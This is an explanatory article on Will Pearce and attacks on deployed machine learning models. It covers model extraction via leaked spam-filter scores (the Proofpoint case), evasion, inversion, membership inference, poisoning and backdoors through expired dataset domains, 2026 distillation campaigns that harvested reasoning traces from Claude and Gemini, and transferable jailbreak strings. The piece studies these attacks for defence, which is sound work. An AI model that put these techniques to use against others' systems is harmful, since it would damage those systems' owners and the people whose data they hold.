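# Will Pearce on attacks against deployed machine learning systems

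## Pearce's work and the main attacks on machine learning models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. The field developed largely in academic research, but Will Pearce came to it from security testing, where companies paid him to break into their computer networks. He later worked on teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA that attacked machine learning systems.

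Pearce has argued publicly that an outsider who can only send inputs to a deployed model and read its outputs can still attack it. He has also said that the attacks in the research literature matter, but that researchers often demonstrate them on toy problems, from which a business can learn little about its own risk. He regards the model as a small part of what needs securing, since most of the rest is servers, code and access rights that security teams already know how to protect.

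Pearce carried out network operations and taught courses on them at Silent Break Security, a consultancy, according to the speaker biography for *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce, 2021). This was red team work, which means attacking your own organisation or a client, with permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. In *Dreadnode*, a founders' interview on the website of the investor Decibel, Pearce and his former colleague Nick Landers recall that machine learning systems began to turn up in the networks they attacked. They used techniques from academic papers against Proofpoint's email filter. They say the work "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked". It became widely known in 2019.

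Microsoft then made him red team lead for its Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. His job was to attack the company's own models, and he built Counterfit, a tool that automates published attacks. He had been there about nine months when he gave a long interview to Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast in 2021, published as *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*. He said he had no formal background in data science and relied on colleagues who did. By October 2022 he was at NVIDIA, whose biography of him, *Will Pearce*, gives his title as senior security researcher on the AI red team. Later accounts call him the team's lead.

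Pearce is now chief executive of Dreadnode, which he founded with Landers. SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* describes a product, Spyglass, that customers use to attack AI systems they have already deployed. So Pearce has a commercial interest in people believing that deployed models are open to attack. His views cannot have come from that interest, because he had already stated all three in the 2021 interview, when he worked at Microsoft. The interest matters more when judging what he has published since.

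### How a deployed model works

Pearce's (2022) slides for a conference talk, *Machine Learning and the Optimization of Virtual Personae for Phishing, Mostly*, divide a model's life cycle into six steps: data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring.

Processing turns every example into numbers. A picture becomes a row of values such as 127, 220, 100, and a label, also a number, records what the picture shows. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training it takes in a row and produces a prediction, and a second formula, the loss, measures how wrong the prediction is. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce it. After many rounds, the developers save the weights to a file.

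In Pearce's diagram, deploying a model means putting that file beside two ordinary programs, one to process incoming data and one to run the model, and giving the system a web address. A user sends a picture and gets back a label, "bunny", with a confidence score of 0.76, which measures how strongly the model favours that label. In another of his examples, the picture shows a face, the model returns "Will" with a score of 0.96, and a line of ordinary code admits the person if the score is above a threshold.

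Anyone with an account on such a service, including an attacker, has query access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. Pearce writes on an early slide that "Machine Learning requires security because we deploy it into production environments." He adds that the matter would be more or less moot if machine learning had stayed in universities.

### The five attacks

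On 11 November 2021, Pearce spoke at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, with Giorgio Severi, then a doctoral student at Northeastern University. Their audience was professional attackers who knew networks but not machine learning. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi listed what an attacker needs for each of five classes of attack and what the attacker gains from it.

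| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A starting set of data; query access | A local copy that behaves like the model | After deployment |
| Evasion | An input to start from, and the ability to change it | An input that the model misclassifies | After deployment |
| Inversion | Some knowledge of a target label; query access that returns confidence scores | A likeness of the training data behind that label | After deployment |
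| Membership inference | A record to test; query access | Evidence of whether the record was in the training data | After deployment |
| Poisoning | A way to tamper with training, usually by adding or changing data | A corrupted model in deployment | Before deployment |

In **extraction**, an attacker copies a model by sending it a lot of data, recording its answers, and training a new model to reproduce them. Pearce and Severi call this the most fundamental attack and say to use it "All the time". They describe the copy as "functionally equivalent" to the original, which slightly overstates the result. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), cites research showing that exact extraction is impossible and that guaranteeing even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. In practice, the attacker settles for a copy that agrees with the original often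 enough to be useful. NIST also notes that extraction is often a step towards another attack, which fits the slides, since an attacker with a copy on their own machine can experiment on it offline.

**Evasion** means changing an input so that a trained model gives the output the attacker wants. In the podcast, Pearce mentioned bypassing a spam filter or a malware classifier, and wondered whether someone else's face might also unlock a face login. NIST's definition is slightly narrower because the altered input should also stay similar to the original. With images, the change may be too small for a person to see. This condition suits images better than security work, where a malicious program can look strange but still has to run. *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (SpecterOps, 2022), a practitioner's account that draws on conversations with Pearce, discusses this difficulty in detail: an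 attack algorithm may return a list of numbers that fools the model but that nobody can turn back into a working script.

**Inversion** reconstructs training data, or a likeness of it, from a trained model. The standard illustration, which Pearce and Severi reproduce, is a blurred but recognisable face that Fredrikson and colleagues recovered from a face recognition model in 2015. The attacker names a label and searches for an input that the model assigns to it with high confidence. For images this yields only a representation of the class, as the slides concede and NIST confirms. Language models are a richer target because they can memorise text outright, and Pearce told Microsoft's interviewers that people could pull personal information out of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. (NIST puts this under "training data extraction", a confusing name, since it has nothing to do with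 copying the model.)

**Membership inference** tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because a model tends to assign higher confidence to examples it was trained on. Pearce and Severi's slide, headed "Inference", contrasts a score of 0.95 for a familiar record with 0.72 for an unfamiliar one. In one simple version described by NIST, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and declares it a member if the loss is below the average for training examples. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Pearce and Severi promise the attacker "confirmation", which is too strong, because the method produces a guess and researchers judge it by how often it is wrong. The slide also names attribute inference, a related attack in which the attacker works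 out a sensitive detail about a person in the training data.

**Poisoning** is tampering with training data or the training process to change the resulting model. One form plants a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The slides mention a trade-off between impact and stealth and stress that the attacker needs control over training data. That control seems hard for an outsider to get.

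Pearce later co-wrote a paper on that point, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers objected that a vast literature assumes the attacker can alter the data, and asked how an attacker would do it. One way is to exploit how people distribute large image collections. The maintainers of LAION-400M publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose the images that later users download from it, but can't change the captions. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the collection, and earlier work had found that even 0.001% is enough for some kinds of poisoning. They also described an attack through encyclopedias such as Wikipedia that publish periodic snapshots. An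 edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator removes the edit from the live page minutes later.

This is evidence that an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge can get bad data into a training set. Carlini and colleagues did not poison anyone's model and knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks.

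The division into attacks before and after deployment may be too neat, because some models keep learning from their users after release and can be poisoned then. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned this way in 2016, and users corrupted it within a day of its release.

### Gradients and query access

Attacks also differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. The central idea here is the gradient, a calculation from the model's internals that shows which small change to an input most alters the output.

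An imaginary spam filter adds 3 points for every "prize" in an email, subtracts 2 for every "meeting", and blocks anything that scores above 5. An email with three prizes scores 9. The gradient, (3, −2), is how much the score changes with each additional "prize" or "meeting". An attacker who can read the formula can see that adding two meetings will lower the score to 5 and get the email through.

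A neural network has far more weights and no such legible formula, but backpropagation gives the gradient all the same. Training uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss goes down. An attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the input so that the loss goes up. The best-known version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, L the loss, ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ε a small number that limits how much each input value can change. Pearce and Severi wrote near the end of their slides that "the same techniques used to build are the same techniques used to break", which is nearly literally true in this case.

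The attacker needs the model's weights for this kind of attack, which security people call white-box. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a paper that presents Dreadnode's own product, uses the term open-box. Black-box or closed-box attacks need only query access. NIST places a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

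An attacker who can't see the spam filter's formula can still learn from its score. The attacker sends the email, adds the word "meeting" once, and sends it again, and the score falls from 9 to 7. These two queries reveal one part of the gradient. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", the same two queries reveal nothing, because 7 is still spam, and the attacker has to keep changing the email until the label changes. This is why Pearce and Severi rank a label alone as good for an attacker, a label with a score as better, and scores for several labels at once as best.

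Real attacks work in similar ways. NIST distinguishes score-based methods, many of which estimate the gradient from confidence scores, from decision-based methods, which search along the boundary between one label and another. It reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A third method combines extraction with evasion. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to craft a deceptive input, and tries that input on the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, though researchers have not settled why they do.

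NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces offered to normal customers, which supports Pearce's first position in principle. But SpecterOps read hundreds of pages of the published research and found that much of it assumes white-box access. An attack's success in a paper may therefore be weak evidence that it would work against a service whose weights outsiders can't see.

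### The public record

Pearce has not written a book or a long essay on these questions. His own list on GitHub has seven talks from 2019 to 2021, all with slides, but the slides give headings without the spoken argument. "Algorithms are empty, models are not" appears in both the 2021 and the 2022 decks with no explanation. It probably means that a trained model carries traces of its data, which would fit his remarks about GPT-3, but that is an inference from another source. Conference abstracts also need careful reading because they are written to attract an audience. The Black Hat abstract lists stolen spam filters alongside people wrongly identified as criminals and buyers wrongly refused mortgages, although the last two are machine learning failures that involve no attacker.

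The 2021 podcast is the fullest statement of Pearce's views in his own words. He covers all three positions with examples and concedes several points against his own case, including that attackers did not yet seem very interested. However, the podcast is a conversation with friendly hosts from his own employer on the occasion of a product release, and his remarks about what attackers do apply to 2021.

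Papers are more careful but less personal. Pearce is one of nine authors on the poisoning study, so its findings are partly his, but no single sentence can be attributed to him. His more recent interviews cover a wider range of subjects. The episode notes for Craig's *The Frontlines of Offensive AI Security* range from code scanning to battlefield drones, and those for CyberScoop's *Will Pearce on the ever-changing field of offensive AI security* include regulation and ethics as well as model testing.

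## Attacking a deployed model through its outputs

Pearce and Severi call extraction the "most fundamental attack primitive", meaning a basic step that other attacks can build on. They give five reasons: "Control over all inputs", "No adversarial examples", "Transferability", "Provides options" and "A simple attack". An attacker with a local copy can send it any input, as often as they like, without the owner of the original seeing. Building the copy takes only ordinary inputs, which is probably what "No adversarial examples" means, so the owner has no strange-looking inputs to catch. Transferability means that an input that fools the copy often fools the original too. RAND's *Model Extraction* compares stolen models to "training ranges" where attackers can look for weaknesses before they touch the real target.

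Extraction is fundamental, but it isn't always the quickest attack. Pearce and Severi describe evasion as "More direct than extraction", and someone who wants to get a single email past a filter may do better to keep editing it against the live system. A copy of the model is worth making when the attacker wants to do this many times, or without the owner noticing.

Transferability also depends on what kind of copy the attacker has. cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), a post by researchers in machine learning security, distinguishes accurate copies from faithful ones. An accurate copy gives the right answers, while a faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Suppose a spam filter lets through every spam email that mentions a dentist. A copy that blocks those emails is a better filter, but an attacker can't use it to discover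 that mentioning a dentist gets spam past the original. The usual way of copying a model doesn't guarantee a faithful copy, so even an accurate one may be a poor basis for the next attack.

### The Proofpoint case

Pearce had already copied part of a commercial email filter when he and Severi made this claim. Proofpoint sells the filter, which companies put in front of their mail servers. In 2019 it wrote its spam scores into each email's header, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. Pearce told Microsoft's interviewers, "You'd send an email and you'd get one back", with a number such as 900 in the header.

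Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an outsider could get the email back, even though headers normally go to the recipient. If a customer had not set the filter to reject mail for people who didn't exist, the filter scored the message and passed it on. A later mail server then found no such recipient and returned a failure notice with the score still attached. An attacker needed no account and no access to the customer's network.

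Pearce and his colleague Nick Landers then sent a large public collection of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, through the filter and recorded every score. They trained a local model to predict the scores from the text, then studied it to work out which words the filter treated as good or bad. Pearce recalled that the code sat in about 15 files and used several services. Counterfit, the tool he later built at Microsoft, made this kind of work more orderly. Its name is a pun on copying a model, since data scientists call training a model "fitting" it.

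The two men presented their research at DerbyCon, an American security conference, on 7 September 2019. The abstract of their talk, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), doesn't mention Proofpoint and is mostly about how attackers could use machine learning. Two days later Pearce published the code on GitHub under his online name, moohax, as *Proof-Pudding* (2019). *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the code as a way to attack Proofpoint's scoring system by "creating a copy-cat model for abuse".

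On 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk, MITRE added the attack to CVE, its public list of known software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2019-20634. The entry covers both the copying and how an attacker could then write emails that get better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

Accounts differ on whether anyone reached that goal. According to AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used what they learned to get malicious emails past the live system. But the entry summarises the same talk and code, not a separate test. The CVE entry says only that an attacker could do this, and Pearce's account in the 2021 interview went no further than the lists of good and bad words. The copy and the word lists are well supported, but the evidence that malicious email got through a customer's complete set of defences is much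 weaker.

### What a score gives away

An invented filter shows why the header mattered so much. The filter gives every email a base score, adds a weight for each of three words it contains, and blocks anything above 5:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is 1 if its word is in the email and 0 if it isn't. The attacker knows the three words but none of the four numbers, and sends four emails.

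| Words in the email | Score returned | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 1 | The base score is 1 |
| "prize" | 4 | "prize" adds 3 |
| "invoice" | 3 | "invoice" adds 2 |
| "meeting" | −1 | "meeting" subtracts 2 |

The attacker now has the whole filter. Without sending anything else, they can calculate that an email with "prize" and "invoice" scores 6 and gets blocked, and that adding "meeting" lowers the score to 4 and gets the email through.

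If the filter returns only "pass" or "fail", the same four emails all pass, and the attacker learns very little, because each answer carries at most one bit of information. If each of the four numbers is a whole number from −10 to 10, there are 21⁴ = 194,481 possible filters. Three words make only eight different emails, and eight answers can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 filters, so the attacker can never recover all four numbers this way.

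They may not need to, however, because eight queries are enough to find out which of the eight emails pass, and that is as useful for getting spam through as knowing the numbers. But with 1,000 words, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible emails. If the filter returns scores, an attacker can still work out all the numbers in 1,001 queries. If it returns only verdicts, the attacker has to test a sample of emails and train a model to guess the rest. Hiding the score makes copying the filter much harder, but not impossible.

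This explains Pearce and Severi's ranking of outputs, which rates scores for several labels as best. In their example, the model scores "cat" at 850 and "dog" at 149, and the dog score shows the attacker which wrong answer is nearest. Pearce's company, Dreadnode, gives similar advice in its current product documentation, where it measures a copy by how often it agrees with the target. Copies trained on the full set of probabilities agree most often. Bare labels also work, and an attacker can save many queries by choosing the inputs on which the copy is least certain. Dreadnode adds that an attacker can almost exactly recover a model that is nearly linear, meaning close to a simple sum like the invented filter.

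A real spam filter is too complicated to work out with a few lines of arithmetic, so Pearce and Landers needed the Enron emails and a trained copy of the filter.

### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint argued on several grounds that the researchers' copy was worth much less than the CVE entry implied, but it did not deny that they had copied something.

Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy goes out of date. The copied engine, called MLX, detects only spam, not viruses or malware. The score in the header was an interim figure that the product does not use directly to block spam. The "vast majority" of customers also run a second, newer engine, which updates in real time and scores mail separately for each recipient, and Proofpoint says this engine is not vulnerable to the same attack. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low, or 3.5 after accounting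 for the state of the attack code and the available fixes.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail for people who don't exist, which stops the failure notices. Customers could also remove the score header. Some used the header to see scores in other systems, but removing it had "no impact on product effectiveness or core functionality".

The argument about the second engine is the best of these. Scores collected from mail to imaginary recipients are little help in predicting how a different engine will treat mail to a real one. An attacker could have an excellent copy of MLX and still fail against most customers. Proofpoint published no test of this, but it's plausible.

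The five-minute updates are less convincing. They would matter a great deal if each one changed how the filter weighed common words, but Proofpoint doesn't say how much each update changes or how quickly a copy loses its value. An attacker could also collect fresh scores for as long as the header kept coming back. The interim score is "not used directly", but it could still be used indirectly, and a number that feeds into the final decision still shows an attacker which changes help.

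Proofpoint's severity score reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on the system's integrity, so it covers the leak but not any malicious email that the leak might help to deliver. In the same rating, Proofpoint marks the report as confirmed and the attack code as functional. It lists every version of its Email Protection product as affected.

So the central claim holds. Two outsiders copied part of a commercial product using numbers it was sending to strangers, and the vendor's own advice shows that the filter did not need to send them. But Proofpoint's reply seriously weakens the further claim that an attacker who copies one engine can get past the whole product.

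### The altered receipt

When Microsoft's interviewers asked for stories of Counterfit in the wild, Pearce said he didn't think there were any and described a test of expense fraud instead. In this example of evasion, someone spends $20, changes the 2 on the receipt to a 3, claims $30 and keeps the difference.

Pearce added that many such systems keep a person involved. Typically, a claim goes to a human reviewer if the model's confidence is below 90%, and otherwise the system accepts the model's answer. This catches attempts that produce low confidence scores, but not wrong answers given with high confidence. The attacker therefore has to produce a wrong answer with high confidence, and can tell when they have succeeded if they can see the confidence score.

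He did not name the system, say how he altered the digit, or report how often the attack worked. How he altered it matters because the model misread the receipt only if a person would still read $20. If a person would also see a 3, the model read the receipt correctly, and the fraud is an ordinary forgery that might fool a clerk too. Either way, the rule means that nobody checks the claims with the highest model confidence.

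### Personal data inside a language model

Pearce gave GPT-3 as an example of a model that leaks its training data. Its developers had gathered as much public text as they could, but, he said, "just because it was public doesn't mean it should have been public". A company that puts such a model online may be exposing personal details to everyone who can query it, without knowing the model contains them.

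Lecture notes from Northeastern University define memorisation more exactly. An attacker can extract a string from a model if some opening text makes that string the model's most likely continuation. The string is "k-eidetic memorized" if it is extractable and appears in at most k training examples. Memorising a phone number that appeared in a single document, where k is 1, is a privacy problem, while memorising a famous poem that appears on thousands of websites is of little concern. In practice the attacker generates a large amount of text and then has to separate the training data from what the model made up.

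This led Pearce to a question about compliance. A company knows which rules apply to a database of personal data, but do the same rules apply to a model that holds the same data? He said that security people would answer yes but that many data scientists were "not there yet". Later that year, he and Severi asked their Black Hat audience whether a machine learning system counts as an information system and, if so, who is responsible for securing it.

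The security people have a good argument. If an outsider can get a phone number by querying a model, the harm to the number's owner is the same as if it had come from a database. But the rules may be much harder to follow for a model. A database administrator can list the people in a table and delete one of them, but there is no way to list everything a model has memorised. Deleting a document from the training set also doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. If a test fails to extract the number, the model may still have memorised it, since another prompt might succeed.

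At Microsoft, Pearce attacked many of the company's products just by setting up his own account. For high-impact cases, such as those involving personal data, he arranged a formal project with the team responsible and agreed on rules of engagement.

### The copying of language models in 2026

Extraction has since become the subject of a commercial dispute. The companies involved often call it distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distill another company's model without permission.

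On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's language model. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk. Google attributed the attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers around the world. It had not seen state-backed hacking groups attack its models directly.

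OpenAI sent a memo to a US congressional committee on the same day. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI alleged that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote code to collect the outputs of American models "for distillation in programmatic ways" and reached the models through third parties that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) says OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences.

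The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

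By September the numbers were much bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals may therefore include something closer to unauthorised resale as well as copying. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company information. A model trained on them could memorise these details, which bears on Pearce's worry about personal data.

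These are the companies' own accounts of attacks on themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero, and considers the word "theft" loaded. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Even so, Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that OpenAI's allegations are consistent with Anthropic's. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article adds that none of the disclosures measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry as a whole. It's hard to doubt that large-scale copying is happening,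 but much less certain how much the copiers have gained from it.

The basic method is the one Pearce and Landers used, and Pearce's point about richer outputs also applies. Several of the campaigns targeted Claude's or Gemini's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before its answer. A copier can learn far more from each exchange if it includes the trace, roughly as it can if a label comes with a score. Google normally shows users only a summary of the trace, and Anthropic has its own ways of withholding it. Anthropic says that one lab ran more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked.

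Pearce and Landers, however, wanted a copy of the filter so that they could find its mistakes. A rival developer wants Claude's abilities, so it needs a copy that performs well more than one that reproduces Claude's mistakes. The 2026 reports are strong evidence that people can copy valuable abilities through an ordinary interface and think it worth a great deal of trouble. They are weaker evidence that extraction is the basis of other attacks, because the copiers they describe mainly wanted a product of their own. Anthropic's concern is also different. It says that a copied model doesn't inherit the safeguards against misuse, and that in its own research distillation passed on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges barely touched on those subjects.

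Defence is also harder now. Proofpoint's customers could remove a header that the filter didn't need. A language model's developer can hide the reasoning and look for suspicious accounts, but it can't stop returning answers, because customers are paying for them. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that the companies had had "mixed success" in their efforts against misuse, and that they have to weigh prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

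## Published attacks and what real attackers do

Pearce takes many of his methods from academic papers, but he thinks researchers' favourite examples do little to convince a business that it has a problem. In their Black Hat slides, Pearce and Severi wrote "I get my POCs on arXiv", followed by "Thanks Professor!" A POC, or proof of concept, is code that shows an attack works, and arXiv is a website where researchers post papers. They closed by saying that these attacks "aren't 'futuristic'".

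Pearce told Microsoft's interviewers in 2021 that everyone can see the damage when a red team takes over a company's network or copies a database of personal details. When the team changes a picture so that a model mistakes a dog for a cat, he said, "it's a harder sell and it doesn't quite hit home". A Black Hat speaker had made a similar complaint in the abstract of *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), blaming "noise and hype" for reducing the subject to pictures of blueberry muffins and chihuahuas.

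An image that works in the laboratory, where a researcher can feed numbers straight into a model, may also fail when a fraudster has to upload it as a photograph. Pearce and Severi warn that if an attacker saves a crafted image as a JPG, compression "ruins your work". JPG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and the attacker's changes are often that kind of detail. Many attacks also look for the smallest change that will switch the model's label, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between two labels that a little rounding can push it back.

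Pearce also acknowledged in the 2021 interview that attacking models was "not really on the radar of attackers". He thought it made sense to prepare because new attacks came out every year, but admitted that he and his colleagues "might've missed the mark completely".

### Counterfit

Counterfit, which Microsoft released in May 2021, was Pearce's attempt to make attack research usable for testers like him. When he joined Microsoft, he had to write a new script for every attack. Researchers had published libraries of attack code, but many handled only one or two kinds of data, and he had to test models that took text, images, audio or rows of numbers.

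Counterfit puts these libraries, which Microsoft says include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, behind a single set of typed commands. The user supplies code that connects it to the target model, then picks a published attack. The attack algorithm repeatedly changes an input and checks the model's answer, and Counterfit logs every input and answer. Pearce found that security staff avoided the subject because they assumed it required maths. He told them that researchers had already done the maths and "all you have to do is get your data in the right format".

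Counterfit works like the scans that companies already run on their networks. A team scans a model, fixes what it can, and scans again later to see whether things have improved. Pearce told an interviewer that the tool does not protect a model from theft. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

But a collection of published attacks can't be more realistic than the attacks in it. Counterfit made the research easier to use, which doesn't by itself make the examples matter to a business. It may also still have been too hard to use. In their 2026 paper, Dheekonda and colleagues, including Pearce, write that Counterfit is too complex for non-experts, though they were presenting a newer product.

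The interviewers also asked what would stop criminals from using Counterfit. "I don't have a good answer for you," Pearce said. He added that he expected attackers to go after models anyway, and he hoped that making attacks easier for everybody would push companies to defend themselves. He called this "offense drives defense". According to the notes for a later interview on the podcast Found in the Rockies, he also said that "offense leads defense".

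This reply is in some tension with his view that attackers weren't interested yet. If attackers stayed away partly because the research was difficult, Counterfit removed some of that difficulty. But the methods it included were already public, so a determined attacker gained little beyond convenience.

### Why attackers use cheaper methods

The most detailed critique of the research is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), in which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that academics study sophisticated attacks while simple ones are enough for criminals. Pearce is not one of the six authors, four of whom worked for companies.

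Their first case study is Facebook's defence against spam. A post has to get past four layers, whereas researchers usually picture a single model that examines it and blocks it or lets it through. The first layer checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that ordinary users don't show, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the models that researchers like to attack. A spammer who gets blocked can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response next time. Pearce has said that attackers need feedback to succeed, and Facebook gives them very little they can use.

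For the second case study, the researchers searched the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords, for crafted inputs. The detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of them went through about half of these pages until they had found 100 that somebody might have designed to fool the detector. The tricks were crude. 25 pages restyled the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone computed a gradient to make these pages, but they say they can't be certain, because a finished page doesn't show how it was made.

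A bigger problem with the sample is that reviewers saw only the pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. The most successful attacks make the detector classify a fake page as harmless with high confidence, so those pages would never have reached the reviewers. The study therefore can't show that sophisticated attacks are rare, although it is good evidence that crude tricks are common.

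The third case study is a 2021 competition to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same on screen. Contestants could see each detector's score. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners used 320 queries, while the fourth team used 9,982 and probably automated its work. But the winners were two experts who finished on day 42, and a single person who came third had finished by day 12 with 608 queries. Researchers often measure an attack's cost in queries, and here the attack with the fewest queries seems to have taken the most skilled labour. (The winners were also waiting to see what their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their effort.)

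Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% covered only neural networks and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on a real system, and 27% did not mention economics.

A later example shows how much an attack paper can assume. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined a 2023 attack in which a nurse or doctor looks up a patient's records without setting off the hospital's alarm system. In one version, the attacker must know roughly 30% of a week's record requests, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. The attacker also needs full access to the detection model, and any technical staff member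 who could provide it could bypass the alarm altogether. Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers accept attacks like this too easily but expect defences to be almost perfect.

The economic argument is that attackers weigh what an attack would earn against the money, time and skill it needs, so they have no reason to use a sophisticated method while a cheap one still works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, not the calculation that fools the model.

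Microsoft's red team later reached a similar view. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers that they don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system, and that real attackers are more likely to try simple methods. This advice comes from red teamers' own experience, so it's better evidence of what works than of what criminals do.

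### The case for toy problems

Researchers have some good reasons for working on toy problems. A working group discussed them at a seminar in July 2022, which Biggio, Carlini and colleagues describe in *Security of Machine Learning*. Most deployed systems are closed, and getting permission to test one can take months. Testing without permission may bring legal trouble. If the company updates the system during the research, the work may be wasted. Once the company fixes the weakness, nobody else can repeat the attack or improve on it, so papers on such attacks attract few citations. Using a public dataset of small images avoids all these problems. The working group still thought that researchers relied on toy problems too much and had neglected fields such as finance.

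A stronger defence is that toy problems can expose a flaw long before it matters. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a cat photograph that a model labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can't see, the model labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini agrees that this is no threat to anyone, but it showed that a model can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail.

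About ten years later, language models have the same weakness. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and they refuse the obvious ones, but people keep finding other wordings that work. The link is also partly technical. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, researchers showed in 2023 that they could use gradients to find strings of text that defeat a language model's training, and that the same strings often work on other models.

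Despite the early warning, Carlini sees very limited progress on the image problem after more than 9,000 papers. One defence, presented at a leading security conference, used a model with 92% accuracy on normal images. When he changed one character in the code that tested it, accuracy under attack fell to 5%. He also says that jailbreaks written by hand work on language models, so attackers can exploit the flaw without the mathematics that exposed it. None of this contradicts what Apruzzese and colleagues say about how criminals behave.

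### Whether companies need robust models

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that an attacker can't easily fool with crafted inputs. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

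They set this out in a simple cost model. A normal model has accuracy A, and attacks make up a share p of its inputs. Every attack fools the normal model. A robust model gives up some accuracy, z, but gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than ordinary ones. If an ordinary mistake costs 1 and a successful attack costs k, the average cost per input is:

normal model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + kp

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z)

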